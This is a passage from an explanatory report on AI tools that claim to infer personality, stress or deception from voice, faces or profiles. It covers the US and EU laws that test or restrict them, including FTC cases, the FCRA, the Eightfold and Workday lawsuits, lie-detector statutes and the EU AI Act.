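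The team found some links between stress and the voice, but none that held across languages, sexes and the two tasks. French-speaking women who reported more stress paused for less time while reading, and the loudness of their voices fluctuated more. English-speaking men with more stress had a lower pitch when they held a vowel, although earlier research commonly links stress with a higher pitch. The team found no link in the reading task for men in either language.

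The study may have missed small effects, especially among the 390 French-speaking men. It also measured how stressed people felt "these days" rather than a sudden reaction to a question, and nobody had a reason to lie. It therefore doesn't disprove Clearspeed's claim to have found vocal signs of risk that are the same for everyone. But it makes that claim more surprising, and such a claim would need published evidence. *Beyond the Black Box*, a dissertation on the voices of pilots and air traffic controllers, also describes earlier findings on vocal signs of stress as inconsistent.

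Topalian and colleagues suggest following the same people over time. Comparing a person's voice with their own earlier recordings would remove many of the differences between speakers. An insurer usually has no such recordings of a claimant, and Clearspeed advertises that it needs no historical data.

### Adding a camera at the border

Governments have also paid for systems that look for deceit on video. An American border system called AVATAR analysed travellers' voices, posture and faces, and volunteers tried it at the Mexican border in 2012. Its claimed accuracy was 60% to 70%, according to The Intercept.

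The European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019. A virtual border guard questioned travellers through a webcam, and software analysed small movements of the face for signs of lying. The developers reported about 75% accuracy in an early test with roughly 30 people, who played honest or dishonest travellers. The sample was very small, and acting a lie in a laboratory is different from telling one at a border. When a journalist tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019 and answered 16 questions truthfully, it judged four of the answers false.

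## Law that tests the vendor's claim: advertising, consumer reports and lie detectors

In the United States, a company can sell a personality score or a voice test without first showing any agency that it works. Older laws apply once the product is on sale. Advertising law covers what the vendor tells buyers, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives rights to some of the people scored, and lie-detector statutes ban certain tests at work.

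### An advertiser needs its evidence first

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, it ruled that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a claim made without one breaks the rule even if it later proves true.

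A 1984 FTC policy statement explains how much evidence advertisers need for their claims. An advertisement that mentions a level of proof, as in "tests show", needs at least that proof. For other objective claims, the FTC considers the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. For a hiring test, those experts would presumably be personnel psychologists, who would want evidence that the test is valid for hiring. Vague praise like "the smartest way to hire" needs no proof, because reasonable buyers don't rely on it.

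Clearspeed's claim of more than 97% accuracy is specific enough for the rule to apply. The company would need evidence for what a reasonable customer takes the number to mean. If insurers take it to mean the share of insurance claims the software judges correctly, proof that it detects a neurophysiological response 97% of the time would not be enough.

The FTC has acted against AI companies over claims like this. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of advertising "zero gender or racial bias" without adequate evidence. IntelliVision had also said it trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, it used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of those images with technology. The settlement, finalized in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing.

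Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing on general text had found 53% accuracy, barely better than chance, and it made its order against Workado final that August. Workado had built the detector with academic writing but sold it for writing of every kind. A vendor of personality-assessment software makes the same mistake if it validates the software on people who have filled in a questionnaire, then advertises the result as if it applied to strangers' LinkedIn profiles.

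Both companies settled, so no court tested the FTC's evidence, and neither paid a fine. But the Workado case shows that the FTC kept pursuing accuracy claims after the change of administration in 2025. That December it canceled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the order burdened innovation. But that case concerned fake reviews that customers could generate with the service, not a false claim about accuracy.

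A policy statement the FTC adopted in May 2023 addresses character tools more directly. It covers biometric information, including recordings of faces, voices and gestures, and mentions technologies that purport to determine "personality traits, aptitudes, or demeanor". In it, the FTC warns that companies need a reasonable basis for claims about such a technology's validity, accuracy or fairness, and that a claim can be deceptive if it is true only for some groups and the company doesn't make that clear. The FTC does not appear to have withdrawn the statement, but its present leadership did not adopt it. The statement only explains how the agency reads the law and creates no new duty that a court must enforce.

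No FTC order on an AI accuracy claim seems to have concerned a tool that infers character. The nearest case is probably the one in December 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition to identify people rather than to judge their character. The system wrongly matched thousands of customers to people the company suspected of shoplifting, and staff followed or searched some of those customers. The FTC called this unfair, partly because Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, and banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The unfairness finding matters here because deception law protects the buyer of a tool, and a bad score usually harms someone else.

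### The complaints against HireVue and Aon

Two advocacy groups have asked the FTC to act against hiring tools that judge what people are like. The privacy group EPIC filed its complaint against HireVue in November 2019, when the company still analysed applicants' faces. EPIC argued that it was unfair to score people with a secret algorithm that nobody had shown to be accurate or unbiased. It also called HireVue deceptive for denying that it used facial recognition. That charge depended partly on how "facial recognition" is defined, since HireVue analysed facial movements but did not use them to identify anyone.

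The FTC never announced action on the complaint. HireVue dropped the facial analysis anyway, for the commercial reasons described earlier, and an order might not have achieved more on that point. But without a decision, other vendors didn't learn what evidence they would need to claim that their tools measure "emotional intelligence".

In May 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint about three tests sold by the consulting firm Aon: a personality questionnaire called ADEPT-15, an automated video interview that scores similar traits, and a cognitive test in the form of a game. Aon had advertised its tests with phrases such as "bias free". The ACLU argued that the questionnaire covers traits, such as liveliness and ease in social situations, that overlap with signs of autism and some mental health conditions. It also pointed to racial differences in cognitive test scores.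 Aon replied that its assessments followed legal guidelines and industry best practice.

"Bias free" is easier to challenge than "predicts performance" because a single well-documented group difference can contradict it. Psychologists call a test biased if it predicts less accurately, or systematically too low, for one group, which a difference in average scores doesn't by itself show. But an advertiser who says "bias free" without explaining it has to support whatever buyers reasonably understand by it. The FTC has announced no action against Aon either.

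### What makes a score a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't depend on what a vendor advertises. Congress passed it in 1970 to control companies that sold files on people's debts, drinking, marriages and reputation. The law applies to far more than credit. Under the definitions in the Act, a score is a consumer report if it meets three conditions:

1. It comes from a consumer reporting agency, meaning a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, in order to supply reports to third parties.
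2. It bears on a person's creditworthiness, "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living".
3. Somebody uses it, or expects to use it, in deciding whether the person is eligible for a job, credit, personal insurance or one of a few other things.

An inferred personality trait easily meets the second condition, whether or not the inference is accurate. Most disputes are about the first and third. The Act also exempts a report that contains only information about the reporter's own transactions or experiences with the person. In 1992 a federal appeals court applied this exemption to a laboratory that had tested a worker's urine for drugs, because the laboratory was reporting its own result. A vendor that conducts an interview and scores only the answers could make a similar argument.

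| Use of a tool | Does the Act apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A salesperson reads a client's predicted personality | No | The salesperson isn't deciding whether the client is eligible for anything |
| An employer buys a report on an applicant's social media | Yes, in the FTC's view | An outside company gathers information for a job decision |
| A parent buys a danger rating of a babysitter | Probably | Hiring a sitter is employment |
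| An employer buys a score built partly from outside data | Disputed | The vendor may count as a software supplier |
| An employer has a vendor score its own recorded interviews | Uncertain | The vendor may have no other information about the applicant |
| An insurer uses a voice test on a claim | Probably not | A federal appeals court held in 1987 that a report for assessing a claim was not a consumer report |
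| Someone checks a date | No | Dating is not one of the Act's purposes |

When the Act applies to a hiring decision, it requires several steps. New England Biz Law Update (2026) lists the employer's main duties, and the rest fall largely on the agency:

1. Before getting a report, the employer tells the applicant in a separate document and obtains written permission. It also certifies to the agency that it will follow the rules.
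2. The agency uses reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of what it reports.
3. If the employer intends to reject the applicant because of the report, it first sends the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights.
4. The applicant can ask the agency for the information in their file and its sources.
5. The applicant can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The agency must investigate, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete what it can't verify.
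6. If the employer does reject the applicant, it sends a final notice that names the agency.

These rules would greatly help people who are scored in secret. The mother who scanned Malissa Nielsen never told her the result. Under the rules, a rejected sitter would have received the report before losing the job.

In 2011 FTC staff examined Social Intelligence, which searched applicants' public posts for employers, and treated it as a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. After reviewing its procedures, they closed the investigation without action. A year later Spokeo, which compiled profiles from social networks and other sources, paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges. It had marketed the profiles to recruiters with the slogan "Explore Beyond the Resume". Spokeo had changed its terms to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency, but the FTC alleged that it did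 nothing to stop customers from using the profiles for hiring. Such a disclaimer doesn't by itself exempt a vendor that expects customers to use its profiles that way.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

A case now before a federal court in California will test whether the same reasoning covers an AI score. Eightfold AI sells hiring software to large employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. Its Match Score rates how well an applicant fits a job, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, describe how Eightfold computes the score, largely from the company's own publications:

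1. A language model converts the job description and the applicant's profile into numbers that represent their meaning, so that similar jobs with different titles can match.
2. Other models compare skills, seniority and past employers, predict future job titles, and measure the applicant's resemblance to successful employees and the hiring manager.
3. A final model combines these features, using weights learned from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs.

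Eightfold says that the last model ranks candidates by "likelihood of success", but the examples of training outcomes in its marketing are interviews, offers and hires. A model trained on those outcomes learns which applicants employers chose, not which ones did the job well.

The plaintiffs are two job applicants in California. Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied to PayPal for two jobs in December 2025 through web addresses that included Eightfold's name, and got no interview. She and her co-plaintiff, Bhaumik, allege that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and internet activity. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert". The plaintiffs say they received no separate notice, no copy of a report and no chance to correct it, so they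 can't be certain what their reports contained.

Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform works with data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide (Epstein Becker Green, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026). In its motion to dismiss, it argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). On this argument, an employer using the Match Score is much like one sorting applicants in a spreadsheet, who is not buying a report from the spreadsheet's maker. An opinion article, TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), supports the company and argues that any new duties should come from legislators.

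An earlier case partly supports the defence. Mintz (2015) describes a suit against LinkedIn over a search that showed employers which of their contacts had worked with an applicant. The court dismissed it, partly because people had given LinkedIn the information to be shared. But LinkedIn listed possible references without rating the applicant, whereas Eightfold evaluates people, and "evaluating" is one of the activities in the Act's definition. Eightfold's privacy policy, as Kistler and Bhaumik quote it, also refers to inferences about "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes" and to data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow. If the company used such outside data to score applicants, the comparison with a spreadsheet is much weaker.

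A federal agency once took a position close to the plaintiffs'. In an October 2024 circular on worker scores, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which shares responsibility for the Act with the FTC, said that the Act can cover AI scores and the employers who use them, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Warns of FCRA Implications* (2024). Under the CFPB's interpretation, a developer could be "assembling" or "evaluating" information if it used data from public sources or other employers to produce scores, or collected people's data to train the algorithm. The training criterion would cover many vendors that never look an applicant up online. The Trump administration rescinded the circular in May 2025, FindLaw reports. The Act itself didn't change, so the court has to interpret the same words without the guidance.

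Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's motion on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote about the case some weeks later. On October 1, Mills (2026) still described the question as open in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. A ruling for the applicants would only let the case go forward, and they would still have to show what Eightfold collected.

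Vendors care about the label because it could expose them to large damages. A wilful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000 per person even without proof of financial loss, so the minimum for a million applicants would be $100 million. The similar California law in the suit sets a minimum of $10,000 for someone who sues alone, but that minimum doesn't apply to class actions like this one. Eightfold may have another defence against the federal damages. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that a company doesn't violate the Act wilfully if it follows a reasonable reading of an unclear provision, even if that reading turns out to be wrong. This defence is easier to argue now that the federal guidance is gone.

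### Can an inferred trait be inaccurate?

The duty of "maximum possible accuracy" looks like the part of the Act most likely to expose a bad personality test. It works well for factual statements that anyone can check, such as those in the Spokeo profile that Thomas Robins sued over. The profile described him as an affluent married man in his fifties with children, a job and a graduate degree, all of which he said was wrong.

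Inaccuracy is harder to define for a label like "introvert" or a Match Score of 2.5. Courts generally treat information as inaccurate if it is plainly wrong or seriously misleading. In 2023 the federal appeals court in New York added that an error must be "objectively and readily verifiable". An applicant labelled an introvert could score high on extraversion in a good questionnaire, but the vendor might answer that questionnaires contain errors too. A prediction of success is even harder to dispute, because an applicant who doesn't get the job can't show how well they would have done it. Even if an applicant with a low score were hired and got a good performance review, that wouldn't show the predicted probability was wrong, because unlikely outcomes sometimes happen.

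Applicants would probably do better to challenge something more specific. A score based on another person's LinkedIn profile, or on a degree the software misread, rests on a factual mistake. Humantic AI's software made this kind of mistake in the audit when it linked a student's profile to a reference's email address. Calling a score a "likelihood of success" might also be misleading if the model had learned only to predict who got hired.

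A third argument relies on repeat tests. Crystal gave the same student a Steadiness score of about 30 from a plain text résumé and 60 from a PDF. At least one score had to be wrong, regardless of what Steadiness measures. Evidence that this happens often could show that a vendor's procedures were unreasonable, without proof of the applicant's true personality. No court seems to have decided a case on that basis.

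The Act also lets an agency withhold "risk scores or predictors" when people ask for their file. Other rules give people access to credit scores, but not to other kinds of scores. An applicant could therefore get the facts behind a personality score but not the score itself. The better way to get the score is probably through the employer, who must send applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them, though this depends on the employer admitting that the report played a part.

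### When a hiring test counts as a lie detector

Lie-detector laws ban certain tests whether or not they work, which avoids the problem of measuring their accuracy. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from asking workers or applicants to take a lie-detector test, or from using the results of one. It defines a lie detector as a polygraph, a "voice stress analyzer" or a similar device used to give an opinion on a person's honesty.

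This is why it matters whether Clearspeed's product detects deception. If a shop used it to ask job applicants whether they had ever stolen from an employer, and treated "elevated" as a sign of dishonesty, a court could easily find that the product was a lie detector. The company's statement that the product doesn't measure truthfulness would matter less than how the employer used the result. But the Act exempts government employers and some defence and security contractors, and it protects workers, not policyholders. It therefore mostly doesn't cover Clearspeed's work for the Air Force and for insurers assessing claims.

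A California law that could apply to insurers requires a person's written consent before anyone uses a system that examines voice stress to judge whether that person's statements are true. A person harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is more. If the person consents, the test is legal no matter how inaccurate it is.

Lie detector laws may also apply to interview scores. Federal regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests from the definition of a lie detector, even when a machine scores them, which should help a vendor that analyses only the words. Massachusetts law is broader, covering any device or written examination whose results are used to help detect deception, verify truthfulness or give an opinion on honesty. It also requires job application forms to include a notice that such tests are unlawful.

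In 2023 Brendan Baker used that law to sue the pharmacy chain CVS, which had asked him to record a HireVue interview when he applied for a job. One question was "What does integrity mean to you?" Baker alleged that the software analysed facial expressions and voice and helped CVS judge applicants' integrity, and that CVS had not given the required notice. HireVue had dropped its facial analysis by the time he sued, but a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In February 2024 federal judge Patti Saris allowed the suit to continue. The two sides settled privately later that year, so no court decided whether a scored interview can be a lie-detector test.

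HireVue's marketing had helped Baker's case, because the suit cited the company's claims that its technology could assess qualities such as integrity. Promising employers honest staff makes a vendor's product more attractive to them, but also easier to describe as a lie detector.

### When a vendor has to produce its evidence

Of these laws, only advertising law requires a vendor to have evidence that its tool works as advertised, and the vendor must have it before the first advertisement appears. In practice, the vendor has to show that evidence only if the FTC investigates. Buyers of the tool and the people it scores can't sue under the FTC Act. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though a company that breaks a later order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money.

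State attorneys general can bring similar cases. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its AI made a severe error less than once in 100,000 summaries. Competitors can also sue over false advertising. Humantic AI's product comparison lists only its own product as having "Validated accuracy", and a rival could challenge that claim if it is false. But a competitor generally has to prove that a claim is false, while the FTC only has to show that the advertiser lacked adequate evidence. A rival would therefore need to run its own validation study or obtain the vendor's data during the lawsuit.

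A cautious vendor can also avoid much of this by claiming less. HireVue's statement that its scores correlate with trained raters' scores is specific, and its published research supports it. Advertising law doesn't require the company to show that the scores predict performance in every job for which an employer might use them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would let applicants see and dispute a report, but it has never required an agency to prove that the "character" in it predicts good work. A vendor could meet all of the Act's notice requirements and still sell a score that predicts no better than chance. An applicant who wants to make someone justify using a score in hiring usually has to turn to discrimination law, and must first show that the test puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

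## Law that restricts the use: prohibitions, discrimination and data protection

Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that whether a screening device complies with civil rights law ultimately depends on whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US law against job discrimination.

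### When an employer has to justify a test

The question goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma and a passing score on a general intelligence test for some jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the work. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal whatever the company had intended. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and a case now has three steps:

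1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes an adverse impact (courts say "disparate impact") by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Validity comes up only at the second step. Fisher Phillips, which advises employers, says they should validate personality scores drawn from social media as they would any other employment test, because employers that don't will struggle at this step.

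Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and a personality score decides who gets an interview. If 200 men (50%) and 105 women (35%) get one, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A gap this large among 700 applicants is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 20 of 40 men and 7 of 20 women had got interviews, the ratio would be the same but chance could easily explain the gap, so courts also look at statistical significance.

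An unreliable test can pass this rule more easily than a reliable one. For example, an employer might interview the top half of applicants from two equally large groups that differ by 0.40 standard deviations on some trait. If scores follow bell curves, a perfectly reliable measure of the trait would produce a ratio of 0.73, and the employer would have to defend it. Random error shrinks the gap between groups just as it shrinks a correlation, so a measure with a reliability of only 0.25 would show a gap of 0.20 (0.40 × √0.25). Its ratio would be 0.85, which passes, and choosing applicants at random would give a ratio of about 1.

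The same scores can also pass or fail depending on how many people the employer wants to interview. The largest gap that HireVue's researchers found among applicants and employees was 0.20. With that gap, the ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.70 if an employer interviewed only the top 10% instead of the top half.

### Washington retreats from adverse-impact cases

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), and in September the EEOC began closing its pending adverse-impact complaints.

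The Justice Department goes further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an Office of Legal Counsel memo of June 9, 2026. The memo calls the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional and treats selection procedures such as aptitude tests as "presumptively job-related". Under its reading, an employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose. The applicant would have to prove that this practice alone caused the gap between groups, and that an alternative would work just as well.

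In the memo, the Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues that employers who fear a lawsuit over statistics will start choosing people by race. New Haven did something close to this when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city. The office also objects to the cost of validation. The 1978 guidelines list 34 "essential" items for documenting a study of whether scores predict performance, and the office thinks such demands discourage employers from trying anything new.

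The first concern is serious, and 34 items is a lot for a small company. But anyone judging the study would need many of them, such as a description of how the employer measured performance. The proposed presumption would also be very lenient towards the tools discussed here. Nearly every employer wants conscientious staff, so a score labelled "conscientiousness" would probably seem rational to use, even if it came from a photograph and predicted nothing.

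The memo isn't a court ruling and doesn't change the statute. It binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Applicants can still sue, and Djuric (2026) warns in *DOJ concludes disparate-impact liability guidelines under Title VII are unconstitutional* that the memo can't shield employers from liability. The memo explicitly leaves out age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute.

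The EEOC is nevertheless acting on it. By October it had sent the White House, for review, a plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, though other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. Without those counts, outsiders would find it harder to notice gaps between groups.

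By contrast, the attorneys general of 14 states declared in September 2026 that adverse-impact claims remain lawful and enforceable, according to Mills.

### Is the vendor liable? Mobley v. Workday

Title VII mostly regulates employers, and an applicant rejected by software may never learn which company built it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software vendor Workday. He says its hiring software blocked his applications to more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered them.

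In July 2024 federal judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claims. Mills reports that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the remaining claims and held that California law could cover jobs in other states if the alleged discrimination came from Workday's operations in California.

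Workday denies discriminating. It says its software compares applicants' qualifications with the employer's requirements, and that its customers make the hiring decisions. No court has yet decided whether the software disadvantages anyone, so Workday hasn't had to show that its recommendations are job-related. The memo doesn't cover age discrimination, so the largest group of plaintiffs can still proceed.

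Workday's screening mostly matches experience and skills to a job and doesn't infer character, though Mobley alleges that some applications included personality tests that could reveal a mental illness. The ruling on agency would matter just as much to a company that sells personality scores, because its customers delegate the same kind of decision.

### The complaints over Intuit and Emotify

The Americans with Disabilities Act offers another legal route. It covers tests that screen out a person because of a disability, so an individual can complain without statistics on a whole group. It also bans medical examinations before a job offer. The ACLU has used this law against two products, though neither infers character from incidental personal data.

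In March 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint in Colorado and with the EEOC for a Deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit and had to record a HireVue interview when she applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning, then rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening". Intuit said the complaint had no merit and that it accommodates all applicants. HireVue said Intuit had not used an AI assessment for this job. If HireVue is right, the case is about access to a video interview. The ACLU's concern that speech recognition works badly for Deaf speakers would still apply wherever an employer turns the scoring on.

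The second complaint, filed in California on October 6, 2026, concerns Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" from Criteria Corporation. Applicants match pictures of faces to emotions. The test is meant to measure a personal trait, but it uses applicants' answers and doesn't analyse their own faces. The ACLU (2026) argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism, which would make it an illegal medical examination before a job offer. The ACLU's announcement doesn't include a response from Criteria.

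The argument has a precedent in a 2005 federal appeals court ruling that the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire partly designed to detect mental illness, was a medical examination even when an employer used it to choose managers. Emotify's resemblance to a clinical test is weaker evidence that it is a medical examination, because Criteria sells it to measure a skill. But if California's regulator agrees with the ACLU, employers could not justify using the test as an early screen by proving that high scorers do better work.

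### Rules in four places

States and cities have passed rules specifically for hiring software. Most are about telling applicants what is going on.

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly independent bias audit, published results, 10 business days' notice | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois, video interview law | Notice, an explanation of how the AI works, and consent before it analyses a recording | In force since 2020 |
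| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | Notice that the employer uses AI, and no discriminatory effects | In force since January 2026 |
| California, civil rights regulations | Four years of records; existing discrimination law covers automated tools | In force since October 2025 |
| California, privacy regulations | Notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out | Employers must comply by January 1, 2027 |
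| Colorado, law on automated decisions | Notice, then an explanation and human review after an adverse decision | Starts January 1, 2027, replacing a stricter law that never took effect |

New York's bias audit compares a tool's results across sex and racial groups but doesn't check whether the tool works. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median and divides it by the highest group's share. The auditor doesn't compare the scores with job performance, so a random number generator would pass. The audit leaves out age and disability, and because it uses the median, it can also miss differences between groups at a stricter cutoff. In the example above, the ratio would be 0.85 in the audit but 0.70 for an employer that interviews only the top 10%.

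Enforcement was weak for years. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Mills writes that the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first fines.

An audit can still be useful because it may reveal a gap between groups that no single applicant could see and provide evidence for the first step of a lawsuit. Consent protects applicants less, because an Illinois applicant who refuses the AI analysis isn't guaranteed another way to be considered.

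California's privacy rules come closest to requiring validity. An employer that lets software replace human judgment in hiring can refuse an applicant's opt-out if, among other things, the software works for the employer's purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The rules set no standard for how good the evidence must be, and they don't apply to an employer whose recruiters actually weigh the score themselves.

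### What the EU AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems by their use. Three of its bans concern judgments about character or conduct, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

**Emotions at work and in education.** The AI Act bans AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers cited doubts about the science similar to those of Barrett's team. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say the ban also covers intentions, but applies only if the software infers the emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face, a voice or body movements. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* notes that recruitment counts as work.

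**Social scoring.** The Act bans scoring people over time on their social behaviour or on known or predicted personality characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban applies to companies too. A landlord who rejected tenants because of a personality score built from years of Facebook posts might well break it. Using a LinkedIn profile to judge a job applicant is much easier to defend, because people write those profiles for employers.

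**Predicting crime.** The Act bans assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban would cover a police force that bought Faception's "terrorist" classifier and relied on faces alone. Adding other information takes a system outside the ban only if that information is, in the Commission's words, "real, substantial and meaningful". The ban mostly doesn't apply to private companies unless they act for the police or have a legal duty to assess the risk. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover a firm protecting its own financial interests, which should exempt an insurer looking for fraud. It is less clear whether the ban covers a babysitter rating like Predictim's, because the product's purpose was to predict harm to children.

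### Hiring tools wait until December 2027

Most hiring software is legal in the EU but classed as "high-risk", which brings specific duties. The vendor has to manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The employer has to monitor the system and tell applicants about it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late.

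| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The three bans | February 2, 2025 |
| Telling people that emotion recognition is analysing them | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for hiring tools and for emotion recognition outside the ban | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for public authorities' older systems | August 2, 2030 |

A private vendor whose product is on the market before December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Companies that replace their product's language model every few months may lose that exemption quickly, depending on which changes regulators consider significant.

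Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a hiring tool whose output heavily influences who advances can be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the decision, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, including those that score personality.

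The accuracy duty might expose tools that don't work, but vendors of hiring tools assess their own compliance, and the Act doesn't specify what they should measure accuracy against. A company could report that its tool's scores closely match its raters' scores or questionnaire results, without reporting how well they predict job performance.

### Three kinds of product under the Act

The definitions produce some odd results when applied to the tools described earlier.

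| Product and use | Emotion ban | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Personality from a transcript or profile, for hiring | Outside | High-risk |
| The same score, for a sales pitch | Outside | No high-risk duties |
| Voice-based risk, for an insurance claim | Outside, because the claimant is a customer | High-risk if it infers emotions or intentions |
| Voice-based risk, for a job applicant | Inside if it infers emotions or intentions | High-risk |
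| Emotion from the face, in a job interview | Inside | Already illegal |

The ban doesn't cover text, because text isn't biometric data. Software that infers anxiety from an applicant's voice is therefore illegal, while software that infers it from a written answer is only classed as high-risk. Text may well be a better source than voice, but the law doesn't require anyone to show this.

Whether the ban covers a voice tool depends heavily on how the vendor describes the output. Clearspeed says that its tool doesn't measure stress or understand intent, and the Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A vendor could argue that a "neurophysiological response" is also a physical state. But the Commission says that "emotions or intentions" should be read broadly and that relabelling an emotion as an attitude doesn't avoid the ban. A flag looks much like an inferred intention if an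 employer treats it as a sign that the applicant means to deceive.

The Act's ban on emotion inference seems not to cover programs that infer personality from faces. Under the guidelines, detecting a smile isn't emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. A program like the one Hickman's team built, which goes straight from facial movements to an extraversion score, therefore seems to fall outside the ban, as does a network that infers conscientiousness from a portrait. Yet the scientific doubts that led lawmakers to ban emotion inference apply at least as strongly to conscientiousness. The Act does separately ban using biometric data to sort people by political opinions or sexual orientation, for which the evidence from faces is, if anything, better.

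### Data protection authorities got there first

European data protection law already covers all of these tools, including the ones in sales departments. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, must tell people how it uses their data, and may not collect more than it needs. The law also limits decisions made solely by computer. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose score determines who gets an interview.

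These rules let regulators question a tool's validity, though they don't set a minimum correlation, because it's hard to argue that a company needs to analyse people's voices if the analysis doesn't work. In October 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office warned companies against emotion analysis on roughly these grounds. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said the technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The office said it had yet to see one that met the requirements of data protection law.

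It then audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools and in November 2024 published nearly 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names, in some cases to check for bias. The office said such guesses weren't accurate enough for the purpose. The audits led to no fines, and the companies accepted nearly all the recommendations.

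In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, over its use of software to analyse recorded customer-service calls, and ordered it to change the practice. The software picked up keywords and the speaker's emotional state, and the bank then ranked callers so that staff could ring dissatisfied ones back. The bank told customers that it recorded calls but not that it analysed their feelings. It had identified the processing as high-risk in its own assessment but did little about it. The AI Act's emotion ban, which came three years later, wouldn't protect those customers, because on such calls it covers only the call-centre staff.

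## Why tools are sold and bought before they are validated

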